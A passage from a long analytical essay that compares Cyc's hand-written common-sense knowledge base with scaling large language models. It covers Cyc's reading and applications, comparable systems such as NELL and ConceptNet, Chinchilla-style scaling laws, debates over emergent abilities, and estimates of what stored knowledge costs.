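Growth also made it harder to decide where a new assertion belonged. Dividing the rule base into contexts saved time, since an engine working on one problem could ignore most of them. But Liu counts over 20,000 contexts by 2010, some 50 levels deep in the hierarchy. Liu also cites a study of ResearchCyc, a version for outside researchers, in which a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right context.

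### Why Cyc did not learn by reading

To learn by reading, Cyc needed a program that could translate English into its formal language. Translating the formal language into English was fairly easy. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a paper by Cycorp's staff, shows how a template turns an assertion about the diet of termites into "Termites typically eat wood." By then Cyc's dictionary had over 20,000 single words, 40,000 phrases and 100,000 proper names.

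English is hard to turn into logic because writers leave so much for readers to infer. Panton and colleagues give the example of two sentences that differ in one word. In one, the police arrested the protestors because they *feared* violence, and in the other, because they *advocated* violence. "They" means the police in the first and the protestors in the second, but the grammar is the same in both. A formal language has no ambiguous "they", so the program must choose a meaning. A wrong choice puts a false statement into the rule base, where other inferences can use it.

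One of their examples of successful translation is "Bill Clinton sleeps":

```
(thereExists ?SLEEPS
  (and (isa ?SLEEPS Sleeping)
       (bodilyDoer ?SLEEPS BillClinton)))
```

In words, there is an event of sleeping, and Bill Clinton is the one asleep. Liu searched the literature for other examples of English that Cycorp had translated into logic and found only four in all. They were so simple and unambiguous that Liu wondered whether someone had written the logic first.

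Cycorp published few accuracy figures. In 1994 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that Cyc's grammar program could properly handle about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. A second program could then work out the meaning of most of those if Cyc already had all the names in them. Liu also quotes a result from Panton and colleagues, who combined several parsing methods with a check against Cyc's existing knowledge. Human reviewers judged about 50% of the resulting sentences correct. Analysing a sentence's grammar is easier than producing a correct assertion, so the lower figure doesn't show that Cyc got worse.

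A system that is right half the time can still be useful. If checking a candidate takes one minute and writing an assertion takes ten, a reviewer who reads two candidates for each good one saves eight minutes. But the rule base then grows only as fast as people can review. On Lenat and Feigenbaum's graph, such a system raises the speed of entry by hand while leaving the program's own learning rate close to zero.

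There is some evidence that Cyc's existing knowledge helped it add more. In 2009 a group outside Cycorp used simple methods to extract candidate facts from Wikipedia, then used ResearchCyc to reject those that conflicted with its existing knowledge. By Liu's account, this enlarged ResearchCyc's common-sense knowledge by 30%. A more informative test would compare how well Cyc translated the same texts at 1 million, 3 million and 15 million assertions. Liu found none, so we can't tell whether Cyc's reading improved slowly with size or hardly at all.

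By the 2010s, Cyc's shortcomings could no longer easily be blamed on a lack of common sense knowledge. Lenat said in 2015 that the knowledge pump was 95% primed. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of the remaining knowledge to add was in specific fields such as finance or oncology. Yet in 2023 Cycorp's staff were still checking each new assertion by hand for truth, generality and the right context. Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc often didn't understand language well enough, and hoped that language models could help with the translation.

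Liu doubts that a better translator would have solved the problem, and suspects that much of what sentences convey cannot be expressed in such a language. That is a guess, but Cyc's record is evidence against the three-stage plan. By Lenat's own estimate, the first stage was nearly complete, and the second had not begun.

### What customers used it for

Liu lists more than a dozen customers and government programmes, but found detailed reports on only two applications.

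The Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, held over 200,000 assertions about more than 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. A user typed a question in careful English, Cyc suggested fragments of a formal query, and the user clicked the ones that matched. Cyc then gave an answer and the reasoning behind it. Specific facts could be added quickly, and an intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour.

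Some of Cyc's other work on terrorism produced odd results. A 2003 magazine report credited the system with suggesting that someone might send anthrax through the post, six months before it happened. The same report described a scenario in which 1,000 dolphins, trained by al-Qaeda and carrying explosives, attacked the Hoover Dam.

At the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, Cyc helped researchers find patients for studies of heart surgery. A doctor could ask for patients who had an infection after a particular operation, and Cyc would turn the request into a database query. Here too the user had to choose among suggested interpretations. Lenat and Marcus describe another project with the clinic on links between genetic mutations and diseases. Statistical analysis had found many links, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. For example, a mutation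 might be near a gene whose protein eventually affects bone. Such a chain usually implied something else about the patient, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which the researchers could look up.

The best evidence for the value of Cyc's general knowledge comes from a 2019 talk by Lenat. He said that the work on patient queries had needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the rule base, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already there. The Breadth Hypothesis predicts this kind of reuse. But we can't tell from the figure how many of the old assertions a simpler system would have needed, because every query about a patient might draw on the same basic statements about people, dates and events. One of the former employees suspected that some customers would have done better with software made only for their problem.

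MIT Technology Review described a case in which Cyc used common sense to look for insider trading at a financial firm. Cyc found from an organisation chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, inferred that they knew each other, and flagged a possible case. Few people would think to give a fraud-detection program the rule that people who sit next to each other at work know each other.

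Single cases like this can't show how often Cyc got such things right. Liu found no scores for Cyc on public benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare systems. Lenat often said that sentence pairs like the one about the police and the protestors were a good test of real understanding, but Liu found no score for Cyc on the benchmark researchers had made from such pairs. Liu wrote to Cycorp to ask about test results and got no reply.

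### XCON, ConceptNet and NELL

Other rule bases can help show which of these troubles were specific to Cyc. XCON was an expert system that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to check customers' orders and work out which parts would fit together. It was a commercial success, and Liu cites savings of $40 million a year, but it was hard to maintain. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year as the company's products changed. Its engineers were finding it harder to alter, and they began to rewrite it in a more structured language.

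Cyc had less of this problem, because common sense changes more slowly than a product catalogue, but it also grew far larger. According to Liu, specialists generally thought that expert systems began to have trouble because of their size at about 10,000 rules, and Cyc eventually had 3,000 times that many assertions. But XCON's engineers, who weren't trying to capture common sense and had no difficulty with English, still found that each new rule made the system harder to change.

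ConceptNet's developers avoided most of the labour that Cyc required by asking for much less precision. ConceptNet came out of a project that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started in 1999, in which volunteers typed everyday facts on a website. A program turned their sentences into links between English words and phrases, such as "a knife is used for cutting". By 2017 ConceptNet had about 21 million links, which is close to Cyc's size. Its developers had imported many of these links from dictionaries and other databases.

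ConceptNet's links are much less useful for reasoning, though, because they lack the variables, conditions and contexts that let Cyc's engines build long arguments. A chain of loosely worded links soon leads to nonsense. Developers mostly used ConceptNet to improve statistical language programs, which could tolerate its vagueness. It shows that a store of common sense can grow cheaply if nobody needs it to be exact. But it never began to acquire knowledge on its own either.

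NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was a closer test of learning by reading. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 with several hundred categories and relations and a few examples of each. The program looked for phrases that often surrounded the examples on web pages, used those phrases to find more examples, and repeated the process continuously. After 67 days it had collected about 242,000 beliefs, and the researchers estimated that 74% of them were correct. But accuracy fell from about 90% for beliefs added early in the run to 57% for those added near the end.

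NELL's errors led to more errors. It classified "internet cookies" as baked goods. Because people write about deleting cookies, it then treated "deleted" as a sign of baked goods and added computer files to the category. The researchers had to correct it regularly. NELL continued for years and gathered some 120 million beliefs, but it assigned low confidence to many of them.

Lenat could fairly have cited NELL as evidence for his own view. A program that already knew that nobody bakes files would have rejected NELL's mistake, and Lenat had not let Cyc read from the start because it lacked such knowledge. But even once Cyc had that knowledge, people still had to check what it read. NELL grew quickly but became less accurate, while Cyc grew only as fast as Cycorp's staff could work because the company kept its standards.

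Liu also describes ABBYY, a software company that in the 1990s began building a translation system around a universal language of concepts. It spent over $80 million, but by the early 2010s its managers had concluded that they could not compete with Google's statistical translation, which used no such language. ABBYY and Lenat's company had different staff and products, but both had trouble converting ordinary sentences into formal ones. This suggests that the difficulty lay more in the approach than in how Lenat ran his company.

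### The case for Cyc

Some people who know Cyc well defend it. Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, called it "the first demonstration that symbolic representations and reasoning can scale" to significant portions of common sense. He said that large companies now commonly have rule bases with a billion facts, but that none can express as wide a range of human thoughts as Cyc can. His group had used Cyc's representations for decades, so Cyc had some influence on outside research. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and Lenat's co-author, quoted Forbus in a 2023 obituary of Lenat. Marcus himself considered Cyc a ground-breaking experiment that "never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure. He also pointed out that very few AI companies have stayed in business as long as the one behind Cyc.

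Forbus's claim about range can be true despite everything that went wrong. Cyc showed that people can write tens of millions of assertions in a very expressive language and still get useful answers in seconds, which many researchers would have doubted in 1984. Lenat had promised more, and people who call Cyc a failure have that larger promise in mind.

Another defence is that Cyc may never have been big enough. Its $200 million over 38 years comes to about $5 million a year, and the total is only about twice Liu's figure for training one large language model. But Lenat had estimated in the 1980s that $50 million would be enough, and by 2015 he thought that nearly all the knowledge was in place. Larger teams had also made Cycorp less productive, so it is unclear what the company could have done with much more money.

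The most serious objection to calling Cyc a failure is that outsiders know little about it. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to rule-based AI, looked for evidence in 2015 and found that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. They could not tell how much of it dealt with common sense and how much with special subjects such as medical records, and they found few published examples of its common-sense reasoning. Several organisations had evaluated Cyc but had not released the results.

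In 2016 Davis wrote that most AI researchers, including many who worked on rule bases, regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. He suggested that Cycorp could change their minds by showing one task at which Cyc clearly excelled, even a task the company designed itself. Liu looked for such a demonstration nine years later and did not find one.

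## Why larger language models were expected to become more general

Lenat thought a program could not first acquire common sense by reading, because reading already requires it. The argument for language models draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. If a program needs common sense to predict text well, then training it to predict text should give it some.

### What prediction requires

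A language model might have to predict the last word of "Janelle left the melted ice cream in the freezer overnight, and by morning it was solid." A program that only tracks which words tend to occur together might give a higher probability to "soft" or "delicious", since people often write those near "ice cream". To give "solid" a high probability, it needs some equivalent of three facts that the sentence doesn't state: freezers are cold, cold makes melted things solid, and one night is long enough.

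Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is its average error per token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "solid", a model that gave it a probability of 5% has an error of 3.0, and a model that gave it 50% has an error of 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average error, so it favours changes that make a model more like the second. But if the two models differ on only this token in a thousand, their losses differ by about 0.002, so a gain in common sense may lower the loss only slightly.

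*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes training as a series of lessons that each reduce the model's prediction error by less than the one before. Random guessing has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces that to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2, a model writes sentences that make sense, such as "Jefferson was President after Washington". Learning to match "Janelle" with "she" rather than "he" then reduces the error by less than 0.02 in a sentence of ordinary length. Branwen estimates that people have an error of about 0.7. He argues that closing the last part of the gap must depend largely on learning about causality, common sense and other minds, because by then the model has used up the easier ways to improve.

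A model can also lower its loss by memorising. Branwen argues that a table of memorised sums may take up less of a network than a general method of addition, but no network can memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough text and training the general method should predict better. This is a good reason to expect models to learn general methods for things that come up in endless variations, like addition, but a weaker one for knowledge that affects only a few rare sentences.

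Branwen says this argument felt "too much like a magic trick" to convince him by itself, and he changed his mind because of measurements. A perfect predictor would have to understand what it reads, but training might never produce anything close to one. Training might require more text than exists or an impossibly large network, or the network might keep learning surface details and facts without learning to reason.

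### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported many of these measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied it by about 0.95. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

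Such a law can't hold forever, because it eventually predicts a loss near zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

```
L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b
```

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
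- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because a writer could have continued the same text in several ways. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

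Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so increasing both tenfold requires 100 times the computation. The table shows this calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and for one with ten times as many of each.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
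|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^a | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B/D^b | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

(The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.) Using a hundred times the computation lowers the loss by less than 7%. The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 16% instead of 14%. But the part of the loss above the floor, the only part training can remove, falls by half. Anyone who thinks understanding lies in the last bits of loss to be removed will care more about this halving. Under the formula, returns to computation also diminish steeply, since halving the remainder again would take roughly another hundredfold increase.

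The first column describes Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann's team built to test their results. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which is a quarter of the size and was trained on over four times as much text with about the same amount of computation. In practice, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

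Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

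Hoffmann's own constants were slightly wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) lacked the original data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* they read 240 data points off a published chart, inferring each loss from its dot's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly and implied that a model like Chinchilla should get about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team had used 20, and their two other methods had given a similar figure. Members of the team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had made the published constants even less accurate.

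Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With them, the loss in the worked case falls from 1.97 to 1.89. The correction restored the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows with a short derivation that this ratio stays nearly constant as computation grows, because a and b are now nearly equal.

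The correction matters more for estimating how much improvement is left. The larger model is 0.12 above the floor in the original formula and 0.07 above it in the corrected one. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the 0.07 is only a rough estimate.

### Whether the law still holds

Researchers were still testing and revising these formulas in 2026. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to all of the reconstructed data, and it matched well. When they fitted it only to the smaller runs, it was noticeably less accurate at predicting runs with up to 50 times more computation. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples a model processes at each step, did better on runs with up to 1,000 times more computation. The models in those runs had at most 2 billion parameters, which is still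 small by commercial standards. Loss kept falling in these experiments, so the problem was with the formula used to predict how far it would fall.

Curves that fit the same training runs well can also give very different predictions for larger runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the computation needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another.

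Yet one forecast over the same range was almost exactly right. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about a family of models from an open-source project, reports that the project registered its prediction in advance. It used small models to forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, which took 300 times as much computation, and was within 0.2%. If the loss was near 2, the error was about 0.004, whereas Hoffmann's formula predicts that loss falls by around 0.45 over a similar range. A careful team can evidently predict loss very well, but one success doesn't mean that every curve with a good fit will predict it as well.

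We also have some idea of where the curves come from. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used two measurements of the training text to predict how fast loss falls as the amount of text grows. One is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as they get farther apart. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when the model sees more of the preceding text. Their predictions closely matched the results for small models trained on two collections of text.

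Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found scaling laws in a much simpler setting. They trained networks to predict random walks on a graph, a set of points joined by lines, where each step moves to a neighbouring point. Loss still fell smoothly as the networks and data grew, even though random walks contain no facts about the everyday world. A smooth scaling curve can therefore show that a network is learning the patterns in its data, but not that those patterns amount to common sense.

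### From lower loss to new abilities

The case for scaling treats three claims as one: that loss falls predictably as models, data and computation grow, that lower loss brings new abilities, and that these abilities eventually add up to general intelligence. Hoffmann's formula covers only the first claim, because it predicts loss and not performance on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning or any other specific task.

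Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether lower loss led to better performance on relevant language tasks. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly for decades without any indication of which inventions are behind the growth.

Models with lower loss generally do better on tests, as Chinchilla did, but the trend is less regular on single tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance on some tasks rises steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. They trained a separate neural network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier results. The network's average error across 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve that predicts accuracy from loss. Marin also forecast scores on three well-known tests from smaller runs. Developers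 can often predict abilities this way, but only those for which a test already exists.

### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply. The paper listed several dozen examples. GPT-3 had almost no success at a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, until it reached 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion for the same test. On exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

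The example that best supports scaling is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that this might be because it reads text in only one direction, and proposed a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters. The suspected design flaw was therefore either not the obstacle or one that greater size could overcome. Lenat had hoped for the same pattern with AM and EURISKO, whose methods he thought adequate.

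If abilities appear without warning, people cannot rule one out just because current models show no sign of it, but they cannot count on its arrival either. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p × p × p × p × p. As p rises in equal steps, two ways of scoring the same answers give very different impressions:

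| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the score on a test that counts only perfect answers stays near zero until the third row. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

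Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They had found that loss was improving on six of the tasks with sudden jumps in score, even in models that still scored near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on tests where a model only has to pick a category, not write a long answer that one mistake could spoil.

Later work supports both sides in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice tests by how much probability the model gave to the correct choice, which allows partial credit. Performance still began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks that differed only in their random starting values. On addition problems longer than those in training, the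 networks fell into separate clusters of better and worse performers even with a continuous score, so strict scoring can't be the whole cause there.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Altering the activity of a few heads could bring out an ability earlier than it would appear in normal training. This suggests that some abilities depend on a few components that a model learns abruptly. The overall loss could still fall smoothly if it averages over many such abrupt changes.

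Another question is which score matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that users often need the whole answer to be right, since a program that is 90% correct may not run at all. It adds that researchers may be choosing the smooth scores only after they have seen the jump. This is a fair reply for anyone who wants to know when a model will become useful, although the underlying improvement may still be gradual. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all, and that it remains an open question which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

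The jumps occur on particular tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, and at different sizes for different tasks and models. None of these results is therefore evidence for a single threshold of the kind Lenat expected.

### From many abilities to general intelligence

Branwen supports the last claim by comparing models with people. He asks how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it could predict the next character as well as a person for every possible text, including tutoring sessions and arguments. He argues that such a model could at least replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

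Training minimises an average, so a model can match the human average without matching people "for every possible text". At about 4.3 characters per token, the figure for Kaplan's data, Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is about 0.65 bits per character, slightly better than the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people. The conversion is rough, because the two figures come from different texts and Chinchilla splits text into tokens differently. But Chinchilla was clearly not as capable as a person at everything. It could presumably make up for weaker reasoning by knowing far more names, dates and stock phrases than anyone does.

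An average loss at the human level does not establish that a model has general intelligence. The argument that better prediction leads to general intelligence is stronger for a model that predicts every text as well as anyone could, but no scaling law gives the size at which a real model would predict that well.

### The scaling hypothesis and Lenat's principles

According to Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis, once developers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. This is close to Lenat and Feigenbaum's "Knowledge is All There Is" Hypothesis, with data and computation in place of hand-written knowledge. Under both hypotheses, intelligence needs no clever undiscovered mechanism. Lenat attributed the disappointing results of AM and EURISKO to too little knowledge,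 and Branwen thinks that earlier networks would have worked if anyone had paid for enough data and computation.

Both also rely on breadth. Lenat wanted general knowledge because a system keeps encountering situations its builders never planned for. Branwen starts from the long tail, the many situations that are rare individually but common together. Critics of AI often say that only real reasoning can handle these situations. Branwen replies that, if so, a model that handles them must have learned to reason.

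Lenat and Feigenbaum expected researchers to program the methods, whereas under the strong scaling hypothesis training finds them, so nobody has to know them. Branwen contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind as it was in 2020. In the weak version, researchers must invent the right algorithms one by one and can then scale each one up. Cyc became more like this in practice, because its engineers had to keep adding methods.

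The other large difference is that the rising part of Lenat and Feigenbaum's graph of learning rates was a conjecture, while Kaplan and colleagues had data across their whole curve. Researchers then tested that curve with larger models. Branwen had expected it to bend before 100 billion parameters, which would have made further growth hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its loss was about what the trend predicted. A loss well above that would have counted against the hypothesis. Cyc's theory could not be tested in this way below its threshold.

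The language-model researchers had excellent measurements of loss, though, and lower loss might or might not lead to what they wanted. Lenat's graph did show the quantity he cared about, but he had no measurements of it. Branwen was impressed that GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss. He had compared a figure in bits with one in natural logarithms, and in the same unit the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, correcting this makes his point stronger, because the new ability came with a smaller drop in loss. He then asked what a further drop of about 30% would bring, and answered that he didn't know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did.

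## Where the knowledge comes from and what each item costs

Lenat and the developers of language models both needed an enormous amount of knowledge. His company, Cycorp, paid people to write it down, while the language model developers used text that people had already written for other reasons and paid mainly for computation.

### Writing a rule by hand

One of the facts Lenat listed in 1995 is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. To add it to Cyc, someone first has to notice that everybody knows it. They then look for the most general version, write it in the formal language, choose the contexts in which it holds, and test whether Cyc now gives wrong answers elsewhere. Lenat estimated that all of this took 80 minutes per rule. According to MIT Technology Review, staff adding specialised knowledge first had to learn it themselves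 by interviewing experts and reading a customer's documents.

At first, the people writing Cyc's assertions also had to give each one a number for how certain it was. Nobody really knew the right numbers, and the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's builders switched to treating most assertions as true by default, and sometimes added a statement that one assertion was less likely than another.

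Lenat saw no way to avoid this work, and he called automatic reading and machine learning "free-lunch tactics". He thought even children's encyclopedias were unlikely to contain such facts, because telling people they have to be awake to eat would confuse or insult them.

### Learning a fact from text

Writers rarely state that half a table isn't a table, but they do describe cooks who divide a lump of dough and bake both halves, and people who cut a table in half and can no longer eat at it. A network can predict such passages slightly better if its parameters reflect this difference between dough and tables.

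Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, improves a language model's predictions by calculating whether to raise or lower each parameter slightly. Nobody has to notice a fact, put it into words or estimate how certain it is for the model to learn it. Nobody checks it either, so the model may learn something false or only half right.

A person enters a rule once, but a network usually has to be trained on a fact many times to learn it. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured the effect of repetition in 2024 using invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The networks stored about 2 bits of these facts per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The capital of the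 United States might appear a million times in a single pass through a large web crawl, but most facts are much rarer.

Repetition takes little computation, however. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 420 billion arithmetic operations per token. If a fact takes ten tokens to state and appears 1,000 times, training on it takes about 4 × 10^15 operations, or roughly ten seconds on one current AI chip.

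That price leaves out the labour of the people who wrote the text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain up to 20.5 billion words. At 500 finished words an hour, writing them would take about 20,000 person-years, or ten times the labour that went into Cyc. The text was cheap for developers because people had already written it for other readers.

### Thirty million assertions in parameters

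We can use the figure of 2 bits per parameter to estimate how large a network would have to be to hold as much as Cyc, if we know how many bits an assertion contains. Picking one birth city from a list of 200 takes log2(200), or 7.6 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reused the invented biographies, gives 47.6 bits for all six facts about a person, or about 8 bits each.

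The number of bits in a Cyc assertion is harder to estimate. Picking one of Cyc's 1.5 million concepts takes about 20 bits, so a simple assertion that names a relation and two things takes about 60 bits, and a rule that mentions ten concepts takes about 200. These figures are probably too high because they assume that every concept is equally likely to come next.

| Assumed size of an assertion | Bits in 30 million assertions | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
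|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, like one biographical fact | 240 million | 120 million |
| 60 bits, a relation and two concepts | 1.8 billion | 900 million |
| 200 bits, a rule with ten concepts | 6 billion | 3 billion |

Under the first assumption, Cyc would almost fit in the smallest version of GPT-2. Even under the last, it would fit in a model that is small by current standards. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold about 16 billion of the longest rules, more than 500 times the number of assertions in Cyc.

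Later tests found both higher and lower numbers of bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for small networks that had to memorise random labels. With these figures, the last row of the table would need about 1.7 to 7.5 billion parameters, so the general conclusion still holds.

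The calculation compares how much the two systems can hold, but a bit in one is not worth the same as a bit in the other. Cyc's rule about occupations replaced a million separate statements, yet in a count of bits it is equal to a trivial rule of the same length. Real facts are also easier to store than random ones, because a network can often predict part of the answer. For example, a person's name gives some indication of where they were born.

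A network also uses its parameters for grammar, style and skills, and it learns from much messier text than invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored only a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times.

Limited space may also help a language model learn general patterns. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to store the text. In their experiments on real text, networks memorised particular passages until they were full, then memorised less and relied more on patterns that applied to many passages. Cyc's staff had to find such patterns themselves when they decided which concept to attach a fact to.

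### Facts that people have got out of models

Capacity is a poor guide to the knowledge in a real model. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes an attempt to write out the factual knowledge of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in a form closer to Cyc's. A program prompted the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the things mentioned in its answers, and so on for ten rounds. This produced 100 million triples, each with a subject, a relation and a value. The model's answers cost $14,136. An automatic check of a sample classified 75.5% of the triples as true and 19.5% as false, and left the rest undecided.

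That comes to more than 5,000 true statements per dollar, whereas each of Cyc's assertions cost almost $7. But this figure leaves out the cost of training the model. If training cost about $100 million, Liu's figure for one large language model, and we charged all of it to this list, each true statement would cost about $1.30. The model can also do much more than supply the list.

A fairer comparison would include the work needed to make the list as reliable as Cyc. If a person needed one minute per triple, checking all 100 million would take over 800 person-years. The list's share of true statements is about the same as NELL's after its first 67 days, although the list is some 400 times longer. Most triples link a named thing to a name, date or number, so they can't express conditional rules like the one about occupations. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024)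 had earlier obtained about as many triples from GPT-4o-mini, which outsiders estimated at 8 billion parameters. The length of such a list may therefore depend more on how long the program keeps querying the model than on how much knowledge the model contains.

A better way to test how size affects knowledge is to ask many models the same obscure questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions. Some asked for the year someone founded a museum or a bridge opened. Others asked for a computer scientist's field and one piece of real evidence, such as the title of a paper. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of correct answers. Even the largest model could not reliably answer questions about researchers with only 10 to 50 citations.

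Newer models of a given size did no better on these questions than older ones, although small models had improved rapidly on tests of reasoning. Li's explanation is that better training can make a skill more compact, but a model has to store a founding year because nobody can work it out from general principles. Storing a year that could be anything from 1500 to 2025 takes about 9 bits, however capable the model is.

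Larger models therefore still learn more facts, but each further gain requires a steeply larger increase in size. It is unclear how far this applies to common sense. Li deliberately excluded anything a model could derive, whereas much of common sense is useful because people can derive so much from it.

### The bitter lesson

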